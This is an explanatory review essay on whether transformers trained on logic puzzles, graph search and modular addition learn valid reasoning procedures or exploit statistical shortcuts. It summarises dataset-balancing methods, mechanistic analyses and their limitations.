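A feature of a logic problem can predict the answer even if nobody intended it to. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model that solved nearly every test problem but failed on problems of the same kind generated by a different method. They concluded that the model had learned to use predictive features instead of deduction. Later work supports much of their argument, but also found better ways to remove these features and to teach the deduction procedure.

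### The task

SimpleLogic is a collection of small puzzles about a person called Alice. Each puzzle gives some facts, some if-then rules and one query, and the model has to decide whether the query follows. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions. The meanings of the adjectives don't matter, and a statement that can't be proved counts as false. Here is a small example:

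- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If kind and calm, then brave. If brave, then proud. If proud and rich, then famous.

Forward chaining gives "Alice is brave" in the first round of applying the rules and "Alice is proud" in the second. The third round adds nothing, because Alice isn't known to be rich. So "Alice is proud" is true, with a depth of 2, and "Alice is famous" is false. SimpleLogic puzzles have depths from 0 to 6.

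### BERT has enough layers

The researchers used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018. It reads the whole puzzle at once and, in this task, outputs only "true" or "false". Before training it, they described a setting of its weights that solves SimpleLogic, which proved that such a setting exists.

In the construction, the first layer stores each rule as a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a truth value, and unused condition slots count as true. In each later layer, three attention heads, one per condition, look for a fact or rule whose conclusion is the same adjective and copy its truth value. A condition already known to be true gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other gets at most 0.2. Three true conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while one false condition keeps the sum at 2.2 or below.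 The small network after the attention heads can use this gap to mark the conclusion as true only when all three conditions are true.

Each of these layers carries out one round of forward chaining. By the theorem, a model with *n* layers can handle *n* − 2 steps, so BERT can handle 10, more than SimpleLogic needs. The researchers also built this model in code, and it made no errors. This proves that BERT can represent a valid procedure, but not that it will learn one through training.

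### Two ways to generate the puzzles

Picking uniformly from all possible puzzles would give a poor dataset, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods:

- Rule-Priority (RP) randomly chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-Priority (LP) first decides at random which adjectives are true, and then adds random rules and facts that agree with those decisions.

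Either method can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, but there are about 10^360 puzzles, according to a talk by one of the paper's authors (Van den Broeck, 2023, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*). The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 for each depth, and split them into training and test sets. They also made a variant, LP*, whose puzzles tend to have more alternative proofs. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) by depth, with the training data before each arrow and the test data after it.

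| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | RP and LP → LP* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 55.2 |

A valid procedure gives the right answer no matter how the researcher generated the puzzle, so these models can't be using one for the whole task. Even after training on both kinds of puzzle, the model still failed on LP*.

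Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT hasn't learned to reason seems too strong for the model trained on RP, which solves more than 99% of LP puzzles up to depth 2. The model may work through short proofs and rely on something else for long ones. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations similarly handled a subtracted variable in short chains but not in long ones.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

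A statistical cue is a feature that correlates with the answer without determining it, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. In RP, 49.9% of queries are true in puzzles with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in puzzles with 80 rules. A model that answered "true" whenever a puzzle had more than 40 rules would do better than chance without reading any of them.

The cue comes from logic, because adding a rule or fact can make a new statement provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable. In the example above, adding "If calm, then rich" makes "Alice is famous" true, and no added rule can make "Alice is proud" false. Puzzles with more rules or facts therefore tend to have more true statements. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

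These correlations exist in both RP and LP but differ in strength. A model that learned them from one dataset would make mistakes on the other, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the failures in the table.

### Removing one cue

To test this explanation, the researchers made a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer. They generated ten times as many puzzles and selected a balanced set of the original size. Discarding the excess puzzles whose answer is true from the original set would have left too few large puzzles, cutting those with 80 rules from 2,322 to 339. The researchers balanced only puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP.

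At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only the use of the cue can explain this 7.2-point drop. But the balanced set may also be harder, because it contains more large puzzles with false queries. A model trained on the balanced set also scored lower on it (94.4%) than on ordinary RP (97.0%). This suggests that difficulty could account for about 2.6 points of the drop, and that the other 4.6 are better evidence that the model used the cue.

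Training on the balanced set also raised accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. So the cue caused some of the errors, but most remained after it was removed.

### Why removing several cues is expensive

Suppose a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature have true queries, and *p* is more than half. Discarding true puzzles until half are left with each answer keeps only 2(1 − *p*) of them. To end up with the original number, the researcher has to generate 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as many. Combining cues pushes *p* closer to 1, as in these examples from RP:

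| Puzzles with | Share with true queries | Times as many puzzles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| Also, an average of 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per rule | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| Also, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The average counts a fact as a rule with one adjective. These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be even less balanced. The researchers also argue that there are countless possible cues, some too complicated for a person to think of.

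The second argument is stronger than the first. The overhead in the table comes from discarding puzzles, and a researcher can avoid much of it by editing them instead.

### Matched puzzles with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet did this before probing their models for forward chaining. They paired puzzles that have opposite answers but nearly the same surface features. In the example above, replacing "If brave, then proud" with "If famous, then proud" would make "Alice is proud" false without changing the number of facts, the number of rules or how often "proud" appears.

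They started with RP-style puzzles and measured how strongly several features correlated with the answer, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Average rule length | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

Each puzzle with many rules and a true query is paired with one that has many rules and a false query, so the correlations nearly cancel. For 8-layer models that also learned to write out their steps, this pairing raised accuracy on LP by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the models answered directly. The gain was 9.2 points on puzzles deeper than any in training. Models trained only on direct answers showed no clear gain at the training depths. Vompa and Tammet suggest that removing the cues can leave such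 models with nothing they can learn from.

The design makes it unlikely that the models answer simply by counting rules, so the later probing results are easier to interpret. But a model that could recognize edited puzzles could still use the number of rules, treating it as a sign of "true" in the originals and "false" in the edited ones. The researchers acknowledge that their models might exploit traces of the editing or more complicated features.

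Earlier researchers had balanced false puzzles by how deep a backward search goes before it fails, but Vompa and Tammet also found that this left a cue in place. In random puzzles, it left too many false ones in which forward chaining stops early, so the forward depth could help predict the answer. They balanced the forward depth instead.

### What this means for dataset design

Balancing a dataset rules out only the cues that the researcher balanced, and only to the extent that the balancing worked. Selecting puzzles for one property can also introduce a new cue. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) compared training on logic problems that require many steps with training on problems that have equally long intended proofs but can be solved in few steps. At first, the problems requiring many steps seemed to train better models, which scored 11 percentage points higher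 on one test. But selecting those problems had also made negation a better sign that a statement contradicts the premises. After balancing negation, the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy on any of the tests.

The same researchers measured which steps a problem requires, calling a step mandatory if every proof contains it. When a chain of five rules leads from a fact to the goal, and a model may combine rules before applying them, there are 42 shortest proofs, the next Catalan number after 14, and no step appears in all of them. In FLD×2, a dataset of generated proofs, problems labelled as depth 5 have only about two mandatory steps on average.

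For ProofWriter problems of depth 5, the average is 4.74. This count depends on which kinds of step a proof may use, and allowing more kinds can only lower it, so it doesn't rule out the alternative order in the Erin puzzle. A mandatory step is a better target than an optional one for anyone looking inside a model, because the model could skip an optional step and still have a valid proof.

Researchers have also designed datasets for studying a model's internals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 20,000 pairs of prompts for each of two ways of ordering the facts and expressions, and covers 11 types of logical rule about equally. This balance prevents one type of rule from dominating the results, but other cues could remain. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) instead left whole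 patterns out of training and found that models generalized less well to new patterns with negation.

Questions that chain facts about the world have shortcuts too. For example, consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended solution is to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model could give the same answer just because Johansson is American. Pan and colleagues report in their survey that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when such direct associations are removed.

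*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced SOCRATES, a test set designed to exclude these shortcuts. Every model did worse at combining facts on SOCRATES than on data that allowed the shortcuts. The study then searched inside one model, Mistral 7B, for the intermediate answer, such as the year. Filtering out shortcuts first makes this search more informative, because a correct answer is less likely to have come from a direct association.

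*REALHOP* (2026) tests whether a question needs every step by deleting the evidence for a step and checking whether models can still answer. Lower accuracy alone isn't enough to show this, since irrelevant text can also make a question harder. The deletion test shows whether a model needs the evidence, but not the order in which it combines the facts.

### Would a stronger model learn deduction from broader data?

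One could object that BERT was small and was trained only on true-or-false labels, with too little varied data, and there is good evidence for part of this objection. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a newer kind of transformer on RP puzzles with forward-chaining steps written out. It scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP. Written steps make the task easier to learn because the model has to apply only one rule at a time.

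The choice of training examples also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps could also solve longer ones. According to its theory, the training data must include enough simple examples.

Some large models now do very well on problems with many mandatory steps. Juran and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 407 problems with up to 20 such steps, and it solved all of them. But size doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On problems with 13 or more mandatory steps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 10% at low reasoning effort and 13% at high effort, while Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B scored 95%.

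The claim that broad data is sufficient is weaker. György and colleagues compare two rules for pairs of binary numbers of equal length. One answers "yes" if the first number is greater than the second, and the other if it is greater or equal. With 20-digit numbers, the rules disagree on only about one random pair in a million. The researchers prove that with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of these rules with a probability of at least 1/4, even though the examples could include any pair.

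The proof shows that high accuracy and broad coverage can leave two rules almost impossible to tell apart. It doesn't show that a learner must fail on the rule we care about, because the learner may happen to favour that one. Van den Broeck makes the related point that larger models won't solve the problem, because the existing ones are already 99% accurate. György and colleagues also cite his finding that ordinary training can spoil a transformer whose initial weights solve a logic task exactly.

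Even written forward chaining can fail when the names change. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on similar puzzles struggle with variable names not seen in training, partly because training makes the vectors for unused names almost identical and therefore hard to distinguish. They got models to generalize by using more varied names, making it easier to copy names from the prompt, and freezing or periodically resetting the vectors. SimpleLogic uses a fixed list of 150 adjectives, so a model could follow a valid procedure for every puzzle in it and still fail if "kind" were replaced by a new word.

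## Graph search trained on data where shortcuts fail

The work on SimpleLogic showed that removing statistical cues from a finished dataset is difficult. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead designed a graph-search task so that the shortcuts they could foresee would fail. A small transformer learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly. They then studied how it searched, using a method that doesn't need a reference tree. The model seems to follow a valid parallel procedure, but models that are only guessing also pass the test used to identify this procedure.

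### Lookahead

Each problem gives a start vertex, a goal vertex and the edges of a directed graph without cycles. The model must name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. An edge from A to B works like the rule "if A then B", so the task is equivalent to a logic puzzle in which every rule has one condition. The researchers also ran a version with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much the same way.

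The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, the number of steps the model has to search before it can choose:

*L* = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest competing branch)

Lengths count edges, and a competing branch is a path from the start that shares no other vertex with the path to the goal. Here is a small graph with start S and goal G:

S→A, A→B, B→G, S→C, C→D

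The path to the goal has three edges and the competing branch has two, so the lookahead is 2. Searching two steps ahead is enough to rule out the branch through C, which ends at D without reaching G, and that leaves A. If D led to two more vertices in a row, the competing branch would have four edges and the lookahead would be 3. If C were a dead end, the lookahead would be 1, and the model would only have to avoid vertices without outgoing edges. The path-finding transformer's check for leaves would do this without finding the goal.

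### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. For the naive distribution, they put the vertices in a row and gave each one up to four random parents from those before it. These graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur. In the star distribution, each graph has the start vertex at the centre and several arms of equal length, with the goal at the end of one arm.

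The balanced distribution makes every lookahead equally common. An appendix to the preprint, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), describes how to build a graph with lookahead *L*:

1. Make a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach other branches to the start, each with *L* or *L* + 1 edges.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Add vertices with random links to the rest of the graph, favouring vertices that already have many links.
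5. Shuffle the vertex numbers.

Step 2 stops the model from ruling out a branch because it ends early. Without step 3, the start would always be the only vertex with no incoming edge. Without step 4, no vertex would have more than one incoming edge, so a model could work backward from the goal by following the only edge into each vertex. The path-finding transformer uses this procedure, which is valid on trees but isn't enough for graphs where a vertex can have several parents. Step 4 also creates a few vertices with many links, so a model can't rely on every vertex having few links.

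The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on 883 million examples of each kind. Every position could attend to every other, including later ones. They also trained a model on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. The table shows accuracy (%) on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | Balanced, *L* = 4 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 12 | *L* = 14 | *L* = 16 | *L* = 20 |
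| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, *L* up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, *L* up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The accuracy of the model trained on naive graphs rises as the lookahead increases from 5 to 14, probably because the model is guessing among fewer branches. A graph of 41 vertices has room for up to eight branches of length 5, but only two of length 14 or more. Choosing a branch at random would therefore be right about a quarter of the time at lookahead 5 and half the time from 14 onwards, which is close to what the model achieves. Its 99% accuracy on naive graphs is weak evidence that it can search more than four steps ahead.

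The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scores 99% at lookahead 13, 96% at 14 and 84% at 15, and does no better than guessing by 17. So what it learned extends slightly beyond its training data, but it is not a procedure for every graph that fits in the input.

The star-trained model does well on balanced graphs, perhaps because they have a star at their core. It scores 65% on naive graphs, which suggests that it relies on some feature of stars, possibly that no vertex has two parents.

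### The earlier failure on star graphs

The success on stars is notable because transformers had failed at a similar task a year earlier. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models to write the whole path from the centre of a star to the goal. During training, the model predicts each vertex after seeing the correct vertices before it. For every vertex after the first, it can follow the only edge out of the previous one without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people.

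The cheat doesn't help with the first step from the centre, which is hard to learn once the model can easily predict all the others. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* reports that on new graphs the model picks a random neighbour of the centre and follows that arm to its end. With five arms, it would be right one time in five. In an experiment reported in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), accuracy on the first step improved on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones, so the model was memorizing.

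Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their explanation by training models without showing them the earlier vertices on the path. This removed the cheat, and the models could then solve the task. Saparov and colleagues avoid the cheat by asking only for the next vertex, which trains the difficult step directly. But their model can also attend in both directions, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more.

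### Accepting any valid path

A graph without cycles can still have several paths from the start to the goal. During training, Saparov and colleagues choose one of these paths at random and use its next vertex as the label. In testing, they accept any vertex that lies on a path to the goal.

Suppose the paths are S→A→G, S→A→B→G and S→C→G. The training label is A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time, so the best prediction assigns them those probabilities. A model that always answers A would be right every time under the test rule. If the researchers instead compared its answers with one randomly chosen path, a third of its correct answers would count as errors.

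The test rule deals with multiple valid answers, but not with multiple valid procedures.

### Rebuilding the computation for each input

Saparov and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the model's procedure without deciding in advance what it should look like. For each input, they build a computation graph, which shows how information moves between positions and layers before it reaches the answer:

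1. Run the model normally and record its internal values, attention weights and answer.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight from the final position and see whether the score of the model's answer falls by more than a set threshold. If it does, mark that weight as important.
3. Change each weight in the earlier layers, and mark it as important if the change affects the answer or one of the important weights in the last layer.
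4. For each important weight, find out which parts of the input it depends on. To do this, replace a vertex number with an unused one, or erase a position's label, and see whether the match between the two positions changes.
5. Work up from the first layer, where each position holds only its own token and location. Keep an attention step if the information it depends on has already reached both positions by steps that the method can explain, then drop any step that doesn't lead to the answer.

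For example, suppose the position of A attends to a position that holds B because both store the vertex number B. The method keeps this step only if it can trace how B reached the position of A in an earlier layer. This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern because the researchers test both whether the step matters and what it depends on.

Steps 2 and 3 change each attention weight in two ways, once by setting it to 0 and once by raising it to the largest weight at that position and rescaling the others. The second change is necessary because some positions attend strongly to every token except one, and that token carries the information.

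For example, suppose a position gives a weight of 0.2 to five tokens and 0 to the sixth. The network after the attention head can identify the sixth token because it is missing from the sum. Its weight is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and this test alone would mark the token as unimportant. Raising the weight to 0.2 and rescaling gives all six tokens a weight of 1/6, and the network can no longer identify the sixth. A probe that treats large weights as signs of relevance would wrongly mark the other five tokens as relevant and the sixth as irrelevant.

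The method takes a lot of computation. A six-layer model with 128 input positions and one head per layer has 98,304 attention weights for each input, and the researchers also have to test many changes to the input. They acknowledge that the method needs work before it can scale to larger models.

### Path merging at every vertex

The path-finding transformer joins stored path segments at the last position. Saparov and colleagues hypothesized that their models merge paths at every vertex at once. In this hypothesis, each vertex's position stores a set of vertices it can reach. In each layer, the position attends to a vertex at the edge of its set, copies that vertex's set and combines the two.

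Here is how the set at vertex 1 grows on the chain 1→2→3→…→9, with one merge per layer:

| Layer | Set before the layer | Set it copies | Set after the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 5–9 | 1–9 |

The distance covered doubles with each layer, from 1 edge to 2, 4 and then 8, because the farthest vertex reached has been extending its own set at the same time. A model that added one edge per layer would need eight layers to get from vertex 1 to vertex 9. Path merging, like regrouping permutations, saves layers by working in parallel.

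Each vertex can instead store the set of vertices that lead to it. In the example, vertex 9 would copy from 8 twice, then from 7 and then from 5. Both versions are valid, but they store different intermediate results.

In an appendix, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* compares the direction of search in two models on 100 graphs with lookahead 9. In the model trained on all lookaheads, vertices in the first four layers copy from vertices 1, 1, 2 and 4 steps closer to the start, as backward merging predicts. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, layers 1 and 4 seem to search backwards, and layers 2 and 3 forwards. The researchers suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights. The two models also had different training data, so we would need several runs on the same data to check this.

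### What "explained by the algorithm" means

The researchers rebuilt the computation graph for 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19 and 100 naive graphs. They kept only the attention steps that merge paths or that copy from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that vertex's information to the final position.

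By this standard, path merging explains 92% to 99% of inputs for the model trained on all lookaheads. For an untrained model, it explains 5% of naive graphs, 5% of graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others. The method therefore doesn't find path merging in every network.

But an untrained model is an easy control to pass. The models that fail at long lookaheads are a better test, and they also get high scores:

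| Training graphs | Lookahead | Correct answers (%) | Inputs explained (%) | Maximal merges (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced, *L* up to 20 | 5 | 100 | 98 | 73 |
| Balanced, *L* up to 20 | 17 | 98 | 94 | 84 |
| Balanced, *L* up to 12 | 17 | 53 | 87 | 80 |
| Naive | 5 | 26 | 88 | 23 |

At lookahead 5, the naive model gets about three-quarters of the answers wrong, yet path merging reportedly explains 88% of its inputs. If the two measurements used comparable samples, the model answers at least 60% of the inputs incorrectly even though path merging explains them. An input can therefore count as explained even when the model doesn't search successfully.

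This can happen because the standard checks only whether information about each vertex on the path reaches the final position. Information about the competing branches may reach it too, and the standard doesn't check whether the model can identify which branch contains the goal. The method also starts from the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

The analysis could also discard steps that affect the model's answer. For example, if an attention head attended mostly to vertices with many outgoing edges, the researchers would discard it because it neither merges paths nor picks out vertices reachable from the start or goal. The input could still count as explained. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their models may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs. To test how much these matter, we could keep the path-merging steps, replace all the other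 attention steps with those from unrelated graphs, and see whether the model still gives the right answer.

The standard may also miss valid searches because it refers to a single path from the start to the goal, and some graphs have several. If the model finds a path other than the one the researchers check, its correct search could count as unexplained.

The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 correctly answers 100% of the easiest problems, those with lookahead 1, but even here path merging explains only 76% of its answers. The model may be using a simpler rule for the rest, such as avoiding dead ends, or the method may have missed some of its merges.

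### Merges that are smaller than they could be

In the chain example, every merge combines the largest sets available, which Saparov and colleagues call a maximal merge. A real input mentions a vertex once for each of its edges, so several positions can hold sets for the same vertex. If vertex 1 holds 1–3 and copies from a position where vertex 3 holds only 3–4, its set extends only to vertex 4, even though copying from another position would have extended it to 5.

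In the model trained on all lookaheads, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead. The researchers note that this model did not need to learn maximal merges, because it had more layers than the longest searches that fit in its input required. They think this also explains why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on longer ones. A model that makes some non-maximal merges can still search 12 steps ahead but may not reach 17.

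That is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. At lookahead 17, 80% of merges are maximal in the model that guesses and 84% in the one that succeeds. One small merge at a crucial vertex may do more damage than many elsewhere, so measuring how far the sets on the path reach would be more informative.

### Larger graphs and written steps

With eight layers and the same amount of training, fewer of the 14 training runs succeeded as the researchers raised the maximum number of vertices in the graphs towards 50. Larger models didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, the researchers found no clear relationship between model size, which ranged from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, and the amount of training needed.

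Letting the model write out its search helped only partly. In depth-first search, the model follows edges to new vertices and goes back at dead ends. A three-layer model could learn this for every graph size tested, but it still had more trouble with larger graphs. In another version, the model first selected a visited vertex with an unexplored child and then named that child. On large graphs, it was good at selecting the vertex but poor at naming the child.

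Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale alone probably won't produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. I give more weight to that caveat, since 60 million parameters is tiny compared with current language models. Their experiments are better evidence about what small transformers learn from a fixed amount of idealized data than about the effects of scale.

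### Later work on graph search

Hard examples can also push a model towards a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict which pairs of vertices in an undirected graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers (not lookahead *L*) can solve every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^*L* steps apart, and that this limit is exact if the weights are nonnegative.

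The range triples instead of doubling because two vertices can attend to each other when their sets overlap. If each vertex stores everything within one step, vertices up to two steps apart have overlapping sets. Copying the other vertex's set adds one more step, for a total of three.

Ye and colleagues also showed that, under a symmetry assumption, the model's weights split into two parts. One follows paths, and the other predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. Training on graphs within the model's range strengthens the path-following part, but too many graphs beyond that range strengthen the edge-counting part. This makes sense because a model that can't trace a long path can still improve its guesses by counting edges. Both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm when trained only on graphs within their range.

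This shows that one set of weights can contain both a valid procedure and a shortcut, a mixture that discarding attention steps could hide. It probably doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues had trouble with larger graphs. A balanced graph with 50 vertices has a lookahead of at most 24, and eight layers of doubling should be enough.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) examines depth-first search with written steps. It proves that two layers are enough for a reasonably compact model, while a one-layer model would need a size that grows with the square of the number of vertices. In the two-layer construction, one head gives a high score to unvisited children of the current vertex, and the other gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from, so the model backtracks only when the current vertex has no unvisited children.

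With more layers, the model can look ahead before each move. For *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, their construction covers 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps, or 9 with six layers. The six-layer model trained by Saparov and colleagues handled 20 steps, so the construction shows what some transformer can do but doesn't set an upper limit.

Ma and Sojoudi also trained the second layer's attention on relabelled copies of a single small graph, and proved that it learns to make valid moves on any graph with the same number of vertices. They fixed the rest of the network in advance, which left training far fewer ways to go wrong, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the need for carefully varied data. They note that large trained models appear to search approximately, using heuristics.

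Their measure of generalization avoids choosing one correct path by taking the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to all valid next moves. In the example with three paths, a model that gives A a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of −ln 1 = 0. If we scored it against one randomly chosen path instead, its average loss would be about 0.64, even though it never makes a mistake.

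Some models may find paths without extending them layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict shortest paths learned to use distances between the vectors that represent edges. It contrasts this with the step-by-step mechanism that Brinkmann and colleagues found for finding paths in trees.

On certain graphs, a model could decide whether a path exists by comparing coordinates. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers grids in which edges only ever increase a coordinate. If a model has learned that one vertex is at (1, 2) and another at (3, 5), it can subtract to get (2, 3). Neither number is negative, so a path exists. From (1, 2) to (3, 1) the difference is (2, −1), so there is no path. This procedure is valid for complete grids of any size and involves no search. If the task also includes grids with missing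 edges, the rule is a shortcut, because it can report a path where the missing edges block every route.

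## Modular addition and Boolean functions with more than one fitting algorithm

Networks can use geometry instead of step-by-step arithmetic, just as they can use it instead of graph search. Small networks trained on modular addition can place the numbers on a circle and find the sum from their positions, and researchers have described two ways of doing this. If the reference is one of them, a network that uses the other won't match it, even though its answers are correct. Also, when several algorithms fit the same network, even a perfect match doesn't show which one the network uses.

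### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, p, as the chains of sums did at 23. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. There are only 3,481 possible sums, so a researcher can check them all and rule out a shortcut.

Many of these networks store each number as a point on a circle. The number *a* is at the angle *wa*, so its vector is (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The value of *w* is 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that can differ between circles. On a clock face, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so *w* is 30°.

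The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn, and 1 sits at 30°. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it has to multiply them:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest for the right answer.

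The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), so the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07). Seen from the centre, this lies in the direction 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, which is 1 again. All pairs that sum to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, for instance, lies at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°. Each answer has its own line, which runs through two opposite slices of the pizza. The score is

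|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is 0 for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4 or 3 and 9, so one Pizza circle can't distinguish the sums of these two pairs, which are 2 and 0. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite and the formula always favours the right answer. But the factor can be as low as 0.027, so a small error elsewhere in the network can change the result.

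The two algorithms also need different operations. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the small network after the attention step can easily compute. Absolute values are enough because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two tests to compare a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. The first measures whether a small change to the vector for *a* affects an answer's score in the same way as an identical change to the vector for *b*. It should in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors. The second, called distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, as a share of its variation over all pairs. A low value suggests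 the Pizza algorithm, where the score depends on this difference.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of the two effects (%) | 99.37 | 33.36 |
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept (%) | 91.4 | 100 |

The network with fixed attention seems to use the Pizza algorithm, and the other seems to use the Clock. The researchers also kept one circle at a time and compared the first network's scores with each algorithm's formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in those scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. So the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well, and a researcher who tried only the Clock might have accepted it.

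The Pizza network runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel. With a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. Other circles, with different values of *k*, cover those differences. Each of the three main circles also has a companion with angles twice as large. On a clock face, doubling the angles moves 10 and 4 to the same point, at 240°. The companion gives the highest score to 2, which is opposite that point and is the right answer. With all six circles, the network gets every sum right. A researcher who recovered only one circle might conclude that the network uses a shortcut, even though that circle's errors don't affect the final answer.

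The researchers then trained networks whose attention was partway between fixed and ordinary. Networks were more likely to use the Clock when attention could vary more freely, although wider networks needed more of this freedom to do so. Some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Most networks fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Among those with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of one-layer networks had circular vectors, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future work.

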